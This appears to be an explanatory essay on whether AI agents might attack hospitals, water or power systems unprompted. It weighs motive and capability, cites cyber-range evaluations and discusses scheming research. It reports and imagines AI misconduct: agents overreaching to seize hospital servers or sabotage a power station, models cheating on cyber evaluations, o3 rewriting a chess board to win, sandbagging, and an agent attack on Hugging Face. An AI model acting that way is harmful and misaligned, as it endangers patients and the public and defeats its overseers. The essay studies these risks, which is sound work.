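# Would a capable AI agent attack critical infrastructure on its own initiative? Capability, motive and the evidence

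## The question and the terms in which it is argued

Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce the risks of new technologies. He told the Associated Press in September 2026 that an AI system might not have a clear motive to hack into a hospital, in the reporter's paraphrase. He then turned to people who do have a motive, saying that where there is money to be made, as with ransomware (software that locks up an organisation's data until it pays), or where geopolitics comes in, "it's not hard to see an adversary" using AI to attack critical infrastructure. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026), which carried his remarks, also reports a warning from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that a network of AI bots could do billions of dollars' worth of damage.

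The remark separates being able to attack from having a reason to. Hardly anyone in the dispute doubts that better AI models make AI-powered cyberattacks more likely. The disagreement is over whether an AI would ever attack a power grid or a hospital when no person wanted it to. Sceptics note that the agents which companies have described as "going rogue" were working towards goals that humans had set. Ortutay reports that other researchers find it increasingly plausible that an AI could break away and pursue its own agenda. Aguirre is hard to place among the sceptics despite the hospital remark, because in the same article Aguirre describes how a system that bends the rules to reach its goals might move to hardware its developer does not control.

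### Agents, infrastructure and the computers that run it

An AI agent is an AI model that receives a goal and tools and takes many steps towards the goal without a person approving each one. PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) defines agents more loosely, as systems that work on their own to handle tasks for humans. If someone asked for help with a family holiday, a chatbot could list suggestions, while an agent would search for flights, compare hotels, fill in the forms and pay. Because the agent chooses the steps, it can take one that the person never thought about and would have refused.

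Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure endangers life or the working of society, such as power, water, transport and hospitals. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, as distinct from office computers. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as programmable systems or devices that interact with the physical environment. Its examples include fire control systems and building management systems, which run equipment such as an office block's heating and fans. According to NIST, all critical infrastructures contain operational technology.

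A hospital depends on both operational technology, which runs the ventilation, and office computers, which hold patient records and appointments. Losing either can hurt patients, so an attack can count as "attacking infrastructure" without physically breaking anything. The Associated Press's *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026) reports that after a cybersecurity incident in October 2026, the University of New Mexico Health System sent ambulances to other hospitals, told people not to come to its main hospital in Albuquerque and cancelled appointments at more than 30 clinics.

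### Misuse, accident and the agent's own initiative

Harm involving an AI can begin in three ways. In misuse, a person intends the harm and uses the AI to do it. In an accident, nobody intends the harm and no agent chooses it; it comes from error, neglect or a failed part. When an agent acts on its own initiative, it chooses a harmful action that no person asked for.

Three different sequences of events could lead to the same outage, in which a regional hospital loses its patient records and scheduling system. Ambulances go elsewhere, surgeons postpone operations, and the staff work on paper for a week.

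- **Misuse.** A criminal group wants a ransom. It names the hospital to an agent and tells the agent to lock the systems, which the agent does. It may have planned every step itself, but the group supplied the purpose.
- **Accident.** The hospital's own IT department has an agent install routine updates overnight. One update contains a fault that the agent had no means of detecting, and the records go down.
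- **Own initiative.** An agent at a freight company has a large calculation to finish by morning and too little computing power. It comes across the hospital's servers, works out that taking them over will stop the records system, and takes them over. Nobody at the company had mentioned a hospital.

An accident much like this one happened in 2024, though it involved no AI agent. Ortutay recalls that a faulty software update from a cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and government offices around the world.

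All three outages look the same from the ward. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know what the people involved had asked for and what the agent had worked out before it acted. Even then, some cases would be hard to classify. Suppose the maintenance agent had seen that the update would take the records down and had no permission to go on, but went on anyway to finish the job. This is overreach, which means knowingly going beyond the limits of a task in order to complete it. It counts as the agent's own initiative even though a person assigned the task.

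Human negligence also makes it harder to tell whether an agent acted on its own initiative, because both can be present in the same incident. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risk, attributes the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face to negligence, and rejects the idea of a super-capable AI going rogue. Weak containment explains how an agent was able to get out, but not why it chose that course over another.

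Published lists of AI risks mostly draw the same line between people and agents. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that experts worry about two broad paths to catastrophe: humans weaponising very powerful AI and humans losing control of it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that helps developers of the most advanced models comply with the EU's AI Act. It separates "cyber offence", which includes making large attacks on critical infrastructure easier for malicious actors, from "loss of control", where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The freight company's agent would fall somewhere between these two categories, since it carries out a cyberattack that no malicious actor ordered.

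Older security vocabulary fits such an agent less well. *Explore Terms*, a glossary from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines an adversary as an individual, group, organisation or government that does harm or intends to, and an AI agent is none of these. The law has a similar gap. PBS News' *Hacks by autonomous AI agents raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) describes a policy debate over what should happen when the hackers aren't human. The debate began after technology companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations.

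Some legal duties avoid the problem because they depend only on the damage. Under the EU rules, as the law firm BCLP summarises them, a developer has two days to report that its model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The report would usually be due before anyone had established whether a person or the model initiated the disruption.

### Means, motive and opportunity

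Detectives ask about a suspect's means, motive and opportunity, and the same questions work for an AI agent. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses them to arrange the evidence in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Means are the harmful actions an agent could take, motive is whether it might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed given the safeguards in place.

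Security analysts had a similar scheme long before AI agents, usually in the words capability, intent and opportunity. The risk lexicon of the US Department of Homeland Security, DHS (2010), turns it into probabilities. For a deliberate attack, "threat" is the likelihood that an adversary attempts it, and analysts estimate this from both intent and capability. "Vulnerability" is the likelihood that the attempt succeeds. Multiplying them gives the chance that a successful attack happens at all:

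P(successful attack) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

In the lexicon's worked example of the right-hand factor, guards fail to stop an attack with probability 0.1 and security equipment fails with probability 0.3. If the two failures are independent, an attack gets through with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. An adversary who is certain to try therefore has a 3 in 100 chance of success. If the chance of an attempt is one in a thousand, the chance of a successful attack falls to 3 in 100,000, and if nobody tries, it is zero regardless of the defenses.

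A threat needs means, motive and opportunity. A hospital's network engineers have the means and opportunity to shut the hospital down any working day, but patients are safe from them because they have no motive to do it. An agent with a motive would still fail if it lacked the skill, if it couldn't reach the hospital's systems, or if someone stopped it in time. Accidents, such as a faulty update, can happen without a motive. Of the three elements, defenders control opportunity most directly, but some control it better than others. Ortutay writes that a company like Google could shore up its defences, while schools, hospitals and water treatment systems can take years to patch their software.

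Motive is the hardest question to answer from outside, and some methods for ranking attack scenarios leave it out. They score only the weakness of the target and the size of the consequences, so they overrate attacks that nobody is able or inclined to carry out.

Multiplying the elements also makes them look more separate than they are. According to the DHS lexicon, the probability of an event can depend on its consequences when human choice is involved. Adversaries also adapt. The lexicon uses the term "threat shifting" for cases such as attackers who meet a barrier at one building and move to an unprotected one nearby. The elements are plausibly linked for AI agents too. An agent that weighs its options has more reason to choose an action it can carry out and that looks likely to work, so greater skill could increase both the number of attempts and the success rate, even if the agent's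 goals stay the same.

### Capability and propensity

People who test AI models usually talk about capability, which is what an agent can do if it tries, and propensity, which is how likely it is to try in a given kind of situation. The European Commission chapter treats the two as separate sources of risk. The capabilities it lists include offensive cyber skills, operating autonomously and controlling physical systems. The propensities, which it describes as "inclinations or tendencies", include misalignment with human intent, lawlessness and power-seeking. It adds "affordances", which are roughly what a model's surroundings allow it to do. Its examples include access to critical infrastructure and the level of human oversight. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers who follow the code therefore have to examine more than what their models can do.

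The vocabularies line up approximately:

| Question about the agent | METR | DHS | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could it do? | means | capability | capabilities |
| Would it try? | motive | intent | propensities |
| Could an attempt succeed? | opportunity | vulnerability | affordances |

The middle row fits least well, because a propensity is a rate that a tester can measure, while a motive is whatever in the agent's goals, training or instructions counts in favour of choosing the action. Having a motive in this sense doesn't imply having feelings. A tester might establish that an agent breaks into a neighbouring system in 2 runs out of 100 without learning why. The difference matters after an incident, because knowing the rate alone isn't enough to decide what to fix. In July 2026, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate propensities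 in such cases, including the questions they should answer and the access they might need.

Capability and propensity also need different tests. To measure capability, a tester tells the agent to carry out the task in a safe replica of the real system and sees whether it succeeds. One success shows that the agent can do it, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the tester may not have got the model's best performance or the model may have deliberately underperformed. The European Commission chapter calls deliberate underperformance "sandbagging" and asks evaluators to minimise the risk of it.

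To measure propensity, the tester gives the agent some other job, leaves the harmful action available, and counts how often the agent takes it. Tests like this can easily miss low rates. Suppose an agent attempts something harmful once in 100,000 runs, to use an invented figure. A tester who watches 1,000 runs has about a 99% chance of seeing no attempts, but a company that starts a million runs a day should expect around ten attempts daily. The measured rate also applies only to the situation tested. An agent that behaves perfectly while booking holidays may behave differently when it has a tight deadline and too few computers.

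### The two positions

One side argues that ability alone does little harm, because an AI agent has no reason of its own to attack a power grid or a hospital. In this view, the danger comes from people who use agents as weapons and from careless engineering.

The other side answers that an agent can acquire a reason to attack from almost any goal, from pursuing an assigned task too hard, or over a long period of operation. A capable agent might then shut down a hospital that no human wanted to harm.

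If the motive for an attack can come only from people, developers would do best to screen their customers, regulators to pursue criminals and hostile states, and utilities to keep outsiders out. If an agent can also form a motive of its own, developers would also have to test what their agents do without being asked, regulators would have to require them to share the results, and utilities would have to restrict the agents they have installed themselves.

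## How far AI systems can already disrupt power, water and hospitals

Both sides of the dispute usually grant that AI agents could do serious damage if they tried. To disrupt infrastructure, an agent would have to plan an attack, gain access to the right computers, cause a physical effect, and keep that effect going while people tried to undo it. But testers have measured some of these four abilities far better than others.

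| Ability | What it would mean at a waterworks | Public tests by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Working out how to get from the office network to the pumps | Thousands of attempts, on paper |
| Access | Getting into the network and reaching the computers that run the pumps | Repeated runs on simulated networks, many of which start from a foothold inside |
| Physical effect | Stopping the pumps or running them wrongly | A few laboratory tests |
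| Keeping it going | Holding the pumps out of service after the staff respond | Apparently none |

A lasting outage normally takes all four stages, so a low chance of success at any one of them makes the whole attack unlikely to succeed. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent gets through the stages with probabilities 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, each given success at the stage before. Its chance of causing a lasting outage is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.027, or just under 3%. That is a fairly low risk for any one waterworks, but across 100 waterworks, if the attempts succeeded or failed independently, the chance of at least one lasting outage would be 1 − 0.973^100, or about 94%. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because many plants share the same weaknesses, but the example shows why the resources each attempt takes matter as well as the success rate.

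### Planning on paper

In October 2026, the security company Frenos released a study of 10 AI models, which it did not name. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests. In 2,520 of them, a model received information about possible targets and had to plan a complete attack on an industrial system, such as the software that monitors water treatment, to reach a set objective. Three of the models succeeded in roughly 90% of these attempts.

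The other published scores are far lower. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the strongest from outside the United States scored 36.2% and the strongest American one scored 5.2%. Three models that Frenos classed as frontier models scored between 17.9% and 31.9%. Sabin gives scores for only eight of the ten models, so 5.2% may not be the lowest.

If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model made 252, and chance alone would move a score near 30% by about six points either way. The gap between 30% and 90% is much too large to be explained by chance, but its cause is unclear. General ability seems unlikely to explain it, because Frenos counted some of the weaker planners as frontier models. Outsiders can't investigate without the models' names.

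Frenos also has a commercial interest in the result. CIO Influence, a trade publication, describes Frenos's product as a platform for simulating break-ins to industrial systems, which utilities are more likely to buy if they are worried. But the scores may be too low. Frenos co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that the researchers had used a relatively simple setup and that the models could have done better with better tools.

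Even a score of 90% measures only planning. The models started with target information that a real attacker would have had to collect, and they didn't have to make the plans work. A sound plan can still fail if, for example, staff replaced a pump and never updated the drawings.

### Getting through the network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, comes closer to measuring access. It uses cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model can attempt a whole attack without touching real systems. One range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system.

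Early results on that range were poor. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The most recent models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of the industrial attack's seven steps, and no run completed more than three. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had also failed to finish Cooling Tower. The model got stuck in the ordinary office computing sections, so its failure is little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment.

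AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of the same model then finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere between about 7% and 65%. AISI's blog listed no later result on an industrial range by the end of November, so the institute's best public figure for industrial networks was half a year old and came from a model that newer ones have overtaken.

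AISI's results on corporate networks are more recent and more striking. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on the institute's hardest range, a simulated company network. It has stronger security controls than AISI's earlier corporate range, and its builders did not plant a way in. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, never solved it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. At that price, an attacker could afford many failed attempts.

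Despite its name, Zero Energy contains no industrial equipment, so the runs did not test how the models would handle pumps or turbines. They are still relevant to industrial attacks, because Mythos Preview got stuck on the office computers in April. They are even more directly relevant to hospitals, where losing the office computers alone can force staff to turn ambulances away.

These runs were easier than a real attack because AISI had disabled the cyber safeguards used in the public versions, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. In July, the institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which is a reason to be careful with any single score.

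Models' ability to break into a network is less well documented. The ranges in AISI's May results and those that NIST uses start with the attacker already having initial access. The main evidence on breaking in is a developer's own judgement. In September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its first model at that level. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities*, a model can qualify either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or by carrying out an entire attack on a difficult target given only a general goal. Neither criterion is specific to power or water.

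Open-weight models trail the leading US models, but they matter because a developer can't withdraw one after people have downloaded it. NIST tested models on a 32-step attack in AISI's older simulated corporate network and found that the leading US models completed an average of 28.5 steps. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, averaged 17 steps and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best open-weight model in June 2026 had averaged 11.

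### Moving real equipment

*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes tests by the consulting firm Booz Allen in an isolated lab, where AI models met every objective in eight scenarios. The models navigated industrial systems that were new to them, adapted when blocked, and moved physical equipment within minutes. Starting from a breach at the edge of the network, a model reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

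Booz Allen's *OT Cybersecurity for Business* is a sales page that describes the company's labs as replicas of real-world equipment and software. Booz Allen, like Frenos, earns money from the problem it measured.

Forescout, another security firm, got a more modest result when it tried Anthropic's Claude on a type of industrial controller that water utilities use. Claude helped to develop attack strategies but still faced significant hurdles without human guidance (Jones, 2026, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*). The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the firms tested different equipment under different conditions, but they make it unwise to generalise from Booz Allen's perfect score.

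Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the US have used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, to improve defences. According to Anthropic, this took far less time than a human expert would have needed. That is evidence that AI speeds up skilled people, but weaker evidence about what an agent could do alone.

The variety of industrial equipment is one of the better reasons to doubt that AI systems can already disrupt infrastructure. Two waterworks that do the same job may have controllers from different makers and decades, connected in ways that only the staff understand. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) treats this know-how as the real barrier. It describes an intrusion at the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, where an attacker using Claude got into the office network, then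 tried and failed to reach the control systems. Dragos, an industrial security firm, found no evidence that the attacker saw anything beyond the gateway to those systems.

Many specialists think this barrier is getting lower. Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, reports that the expertise and effort required have often discouraged hackers from attacking industrial systems, and that AI is reducing both. Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks says in Sabin (2026), *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, that attackers might once have needed to obtain a device or study its manuals. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* draws a similar conclusion from Dragos's annual review, which found attackers mapping the physical control processes of infrastructure in 2025. Still, a manual covers only a type of device. An agent would have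 to find out on the spot, perhaps by trial and error, how a particular plant uses it.

Trial and error is dangerous in industrial systems. Sabin notes that these systems, unlike typical corporate networks, can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands, so even an unsuccessful attack could disrupt essential services. For example, a controller that freezes for a minute may leave a pump stopped, or leave it running when it should have stopped. Operators may also shut a process down themselves if they no longer trust what their screens show.

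An agent could therefore cause an outage without having the skill to cause one deliberately. If the freight company's agent had searched for computing power at a waterworks instead of a hospital, it might have disrupted a controller while looking around. It would have broken in on its own initiative, but caused the outage by accident.

### Shared software and slow repairs

Widespread failures can happen without an attacker. On 19 July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike released the faulty update that Ortutay recalled. Microsoft estimated that it crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the total. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, but people had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand, one at a time. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed procedures. The mistake had such wide effects because so many organisations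 had installed the same program and given it deep access to their computers.

CrowdStrike already had permission to change the software on every one of those machines. Getting that access is the hard part for an outsider, so the outage doesn't show that an AI agent could do the same. It is better evidence of how much damage such access allows, which depends on how many organisations rely on the same software. Causing that damage may take very little sophistication.

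Small utilities have more ordinary weaknesses, and they are slow to fix them. A waterworks can't simply close while someone installs an update, and even testing the update can interrupt the supply. Some industrial equipment is too old to update. Many operators are also short of staff and money, and those that depend on public budgets may wait a long time for funds.

Regulation in the United States has not made up for this. Sabin reports that the Environmental Protection Agency tried under President Biden to make water utilities adopt basic cybersecurity measures, then withdrew the policy after legal challenges from states and industry groups. Federal cuts to cybersecurity resources have since added to the problem. According to S&P Global, however, an executive order of 2 June called on federal agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI security tools.

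British officials describe much the same weakness. In *Cyber chief*, a November 2026 announcement, the National Cyber Security Centre warned that the country faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and it blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed. Richard Horne, who runs the agency, said the danger was "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Horne attributed it to weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long and that attackers can now find on a huge scale. Three weeks later the agency reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI. None of the weaknesses involved were new, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*.

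The usual objection that test ranges are easier than the real world may not hold for every target. The ranges are probably easier than a large power company with a security team on duty all night, but a small-town waterworks with one overworked technician may well be easier to get into than Zero Energy.

### Keeping a system down

No public test seems to have measured whether an agent could keep a plant out of action once people started to respond. The networks in AISI's published tests had no human defenders, although the institute said in May that it was adding active defences to its ranges. Staff at a real plant can disconnect the network, restore software from backups, replace a controller and open a valve by hand. An agent that exists only as software has no obvious way to stop the manual work.

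Manual operation has limits, however. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation. Only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours, though some of the others could presumably do so in part. For many operators, a three-day outage would therefore be much worse than three one-day outages, which makes an agent's ability to resist repair very important.

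The damage can also outlast the attacker's presence, because broken machinery has to be replaced. In August 2026, US agencies warned that attacks on poorly protected controllers could damage equipment and cause cascading effects (Greig, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, 2026). Two months later, attackers whom France has linked to Iran tampered with refrigeration controllers at more than 700 French shops. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) reports fires, damaged equipment and food losses in the tens of millions of euros.

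Large systems have held up better than single sites. Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) describes an attack on a substation near Cologne, Germany, that knocked out generating units with a combined capacity of 4,200 megawatts, about as much as three or four large nuclear reactors. The wider electricity supply remained stable. The attack was physical sabotage by people, but the reserves that covered the loss would also be available in a cyberattack. In the summer of 2026, a British power plant shut down for four days after hackers broke in, with no reported effect on the wider supply. Attacks on American water systems around the same time changed water pressure in some towns and led to precautionary boil-water notices.

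### What the capability premise can assert

As of late 2026, the best AI agents, with their cyber safeguards off, can plan attacks on industrial systems from information they are given, get through a well-secured simulated company network without human help, and operate physical equipment in a laboratory. It is reasonable to infer that such an agent could cause a short outage at some poorly defended utility or hospital. No published test shows this directly, but human attackers have already caused outages of that size, and an agent might cause one by mistake.

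The evidence doesn't support the claim that an agent could black out a region or keep a city without water for weeks. To do that, an agent would have to defeat staffed plants, reserves and repair crews, none of which are included in the public tests. The lack of such tests doesn't prove that agents can't do it. In about three months, the best models went from completing three of the seven steps on AISI's industrial range to finishing the whole attack. The argument about motive doesn't depend on damage to a whole city or region, since an agent that closed a single hospital for a day could already cause deaths.

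## What counts as a motive, and whose motive it is

The freight company's agent had a motive, in the sense defined earlier, to take over the hospital's servers. It needed computing power to finish its calculation, and that counted in favour of the takeover. A tester could check this by giving the agent enough computers of its own and running it again. If it then left the hospital alone, the shortage of computing power was at least part of the motive. The tester would not need to establish whether the agent felt anything or bore the patients any ill will.

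The technology writer Azeem Azhar makes a similar point about the attack on Hugging Face in *AI doesn’t need a mind to run amok* (2026), arguing that the risk doesn't depend on whether AI models have agency, volition or consciousness. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) compares AI agents to the genie who grants a wish literally, and warns that debates about consciousness distract from the harm that badly specified goals already cause. But its examples include YouTube's recommendation system, which promoted controversy because it kept people watching. That system did harm in pursuit of a goal, but it could only choose which video to show next. Asking about motive is more useful when a system can take many different actions, including an attack.

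### Does the word treat software as a person?

"Motive" is a word for people, and some critics think it is a mistake to apply such words to software at all. *AI and World Models* (2026) states that a language model contains no beliefs, feelings, consciousness or intelligence. According to the paper, people habitually see a mind in anything that can hold a conversation, so users assume that a model has mental states like their own, and this has created a major problem in the application of AI.

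*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI, 2025) makes a more careful case by comparing research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Those attempts produced impressive anecdotes, such as the chimp Washoe signing "water bird" on first seeing a swan. But when the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted the signs of his own chimp, Nim, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a string of requests for an orange, and could be explained simply by Nim signing until the treat arrived.

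Summerfield and colleagues think that AI researchers risk the same error when they write that models are "willing" to do harm or "understand" that they are scheming. They suggest that a model is like an actor who can play a gangster convincingly. The audience learns little from the performance about what the actor wants or how the actor will behave offstage. They add that a sinister story can make an ordinary result look alarming. People worry about survival instincts when a model wavers between an instruction to finish its work and an instruction to shut down, but not when it wavers between recommending two desserts.

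The best-known defence of talking about a machine's goals comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three ways of predicting a chess computer's next move:

- **The physical stance.** Work out what the circuits will do from the laws of physics. This is possible in principle and hopeless in practice.
- **The design stance.** Follow the program step by step. By 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex even for their designers to do this.
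- **The intentional stance.** Assume that the computer has certain goals and certain information, and work out the most reasonable move.

A person playing chess against a computer can best predict its moves by taking the intentional stance. The player bases the prediction on the goals they ascribe to the computer, the constraints on its moves, and the information it has, including any misinformation. Dennett remarks that anyone may refuse to take this stance toward the computer "and accept its checkmates". He admits that the stance is a kind of anthropomorphism but calls it "conceptually innocent", because it carries over only rationality, perception and action from the human case and doesn't require the computer to enjoy winning.

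The stance would be worthless if it fitted everything equally well. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the example of a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we could predict that without it. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett adds a stricter test, the "unity condition". An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to many different signals. Bennett points out in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that a purely mechanical account is unlikely to identify anything that these behaviours share and others lack. The goal of getting food unites them. A thermostat would presumably fail the test, because one simple mechanism explains everything it does.

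A claim that an agent has a motive can therefore turn out to be false. Suppose an investigator thinks the freight company's agent was after computing power. If so, blocking its way into the hospital should make it look for computers elsewhere, perhaps at a university, and giving it more computers should end the search. If the agent kept trying the hospital in the same way whatever anyone changed, a faulty routine would be a better explanation.

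Some philosophers go further. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if ascribing agency to AI systems is useful, that is good evidence that they really are intentional agents. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that many theories of belief and desire imply that agents built on language models can have both. We can predict what an agent will do to a waterworks without settling these questions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the intentional stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about the system's real nature.

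In practice, the stance also works less well on language models than on animals. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain why in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. An agent's beliefs, desires and actions are linked, so an observer who knows two of them can often infer the third. We can safely assume that a dog wants food, so its behaviour near an unattended plate reveals what it believes about the plate. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain. Changing the prompt can change what the model treats as true, and the model may treat a described situation as role-play.

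Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind also separate planned behaviour from conditioned responses. An opossum that plays dead is following an instinct, while a poker player who bluffs is relying on what the other players will think. A model trained to give wrong answers to any user called Alice is probably closer to the opossum. An agent could likewise have a trained habit of trying every password it finds, without any goal that breaking in would serve. Testers can check for a goal by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the behaviour changes as it would if the agent had that goal. Smith and colleagues expect this to be easier with agents than with chatbots, because an agent's actions can contradict its words.

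The comparison with an actor is also weaker when the model has real tools. Unlike an actor with a prop gun, an agent playing a saboteur can do real damage, such as stopping the water if it is connected to a working pump. The role has then given the agent a motive in the sense that matters to the people who need the water. Summerfield and colleagues are still right that behaviour in one contrived role is a poor guide to how often an agent would do the same thing elsewhere. Their objection weakens many estimates of propensity, but it doesn't show that agents can't have motives.

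### Five sources of a harmful choice

Suppose an agent takes down a hospital's records for a day. Dennett's three ingredients suggest three possible sources of this action: a harmful goal, too little weight given to a constraint, or false information. Dividing the goals by where they came from brings the total to five sources.

| Source of the choice | How it could lead to the outage | What would remove the motive |
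|---|---|---|
| A final goal of harm | The agent pursues the outage for its own sake | Changing the agent's goals |
| An instrumental goal | The agent pursues its own continued operation and takes the servers to run on | Making the servers useless for that purpose |
| A task pursued past its limits | The freight company's agent takes the servers to finish its calculation, against its instructions | Cancelling the calculation, or supplying enough computers |
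| A mistaken belief | An agent in a security exercise attacks the real hospital, taking it for a practice copy | Correcting the information |
| A purpose supplied by a person | A criminal group orders the attack to collect a ransom | Withdrawing the order, if the agent accepts this |

Films usually give machines a final goal of harm. This is the only one of the five motives that would lead an agent to cause an outage even if the outage achieved nothing else.

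Overreach also involves instrumental reasoning, since the agent takes the servers as a means to an end. It has its own row because that end is a task a person assigned, so cancelling the task should remove the agent's reason for taking the servers. If the agent kept collecting servers after the freight company cancelled the calculation, overreach could no longer explain its behaviour, and an investigator would have to look for another goal.

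Mistaken belief is the hardest case to classify. The agent chooses to attack, and nobody asked it to attack a real hospital, so the attack counts as its own initiative. But it is weak evidence that the agent would knowingly harm a hospital. The investigator would want to know whether the agent still attacks when it has the right information, because that would show the mistake wasn't the reason.

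An agent's statement that it took the hospital for an exercise wouldn't settle what it believed, and neither would a test showing that it can tell exercises from real situations. Summerfield and colleagues discuss an experiment in which models read transcripts of conversations and judged, better than chance, which ones came from tests. They point out that judging a transcript is different from knowing that one is being tested. An image classifier can sort indoor photographs from outdoor ones without being able to tell whether its own computer is indoors. Similarly, an agent might do well on the transcripts and still mistake a real hospital for an exercise.

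### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a 23-year-old graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. According to Azhar, it infected some 6,000 computers within a day, about a tenth of the internet at the time, and many of them collapsed under the load. Some institutions disconnected themselves for days. Morris had designed the program to use little of each machine's processing time, but it spread much more aggressively than he had expected.

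The worm had no motive. It copied itself in the same way whatever the results, and its code explains everything it did. Morris had a motive for releasing it but apparently none for crashing the computers. The damage was therefore an accident, although it followed from a deliberate and unauthorised act.

American courts convicted Morris anyway, though he avoided prison. In 1991 an appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove he meant to get into the computers without permission, but not that he meant to do damage.

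The case shows that software can do widespread harm without a motive. The worm couldn't respond to the news that university computers were failing, but an AI agent that received this news could slow down, stop, or carry on because spreading served some goal. Its response would be evidence about its motive, and if it carried on, it would be much harder to call the damage an accident.

### An agent told to win

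Imagine that an electricity trading firm tells an agent to finish the quarter ahead of a rival. The agent has bought power for later delivery, so it gains if the price rises. It works out that the price would rise if a certain power station failed, and it makes the station fail.

The firm supplied a non-hostile aim and the agent picked the target, so the attack was the agent's own initiative. The most natural label is overreach, which applies only if the agent knew it was exceeding its limits. The firm may never have written down a rule against sabotage, though a human trader would understand that the rule existed. To check whether the agent understood this too, someone could ask it in a separate run whether the firm would permit sabotage. If it reliably answers no, and still causes the failure when the quarter's results are at stake, overreach is a fair description. If it answers yes, it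 is mistaken about what its employer allows.

Summerfield and colleagues review an experiment in which a much milder version of this happened. AI models played against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, and some altered the record of the board in their favour, especially after the researchers told them they couldn't win by normal play. OpenAI's o3 attempted this in 74% of games and DeepSeek's R1 in 8%.

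Summerfield and colleagues accept the finding for o3, but they object to how the experimenters defined cheating. The definition also covered unexpected moves, on the grounds that a strange move might be an attempt to confuse the opponent. But a strange move might equally be a bad move, which requires no motive. Rewriting the board is better evidence, because it helps the model win and is hard to explain as weak play. Both models are now old, and tampering with a game is very different from sabotaging a power station. Still, the o3 result shows that an instruction to win can lead a model to a method that nobody suggested.

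### When a state supplies the hostility

Some attacks would combine a person's hostility with an agent's choices. In Axios' *The Big One*, Michael Sulmeyer, a former US assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, worries that someone could ask an AI model to pick out vulnerable hospitals and then try to knock them offline. This is plainly misuse even though the model chooses the target, because the person wanted a hospital to go down and presumably didn't care which.

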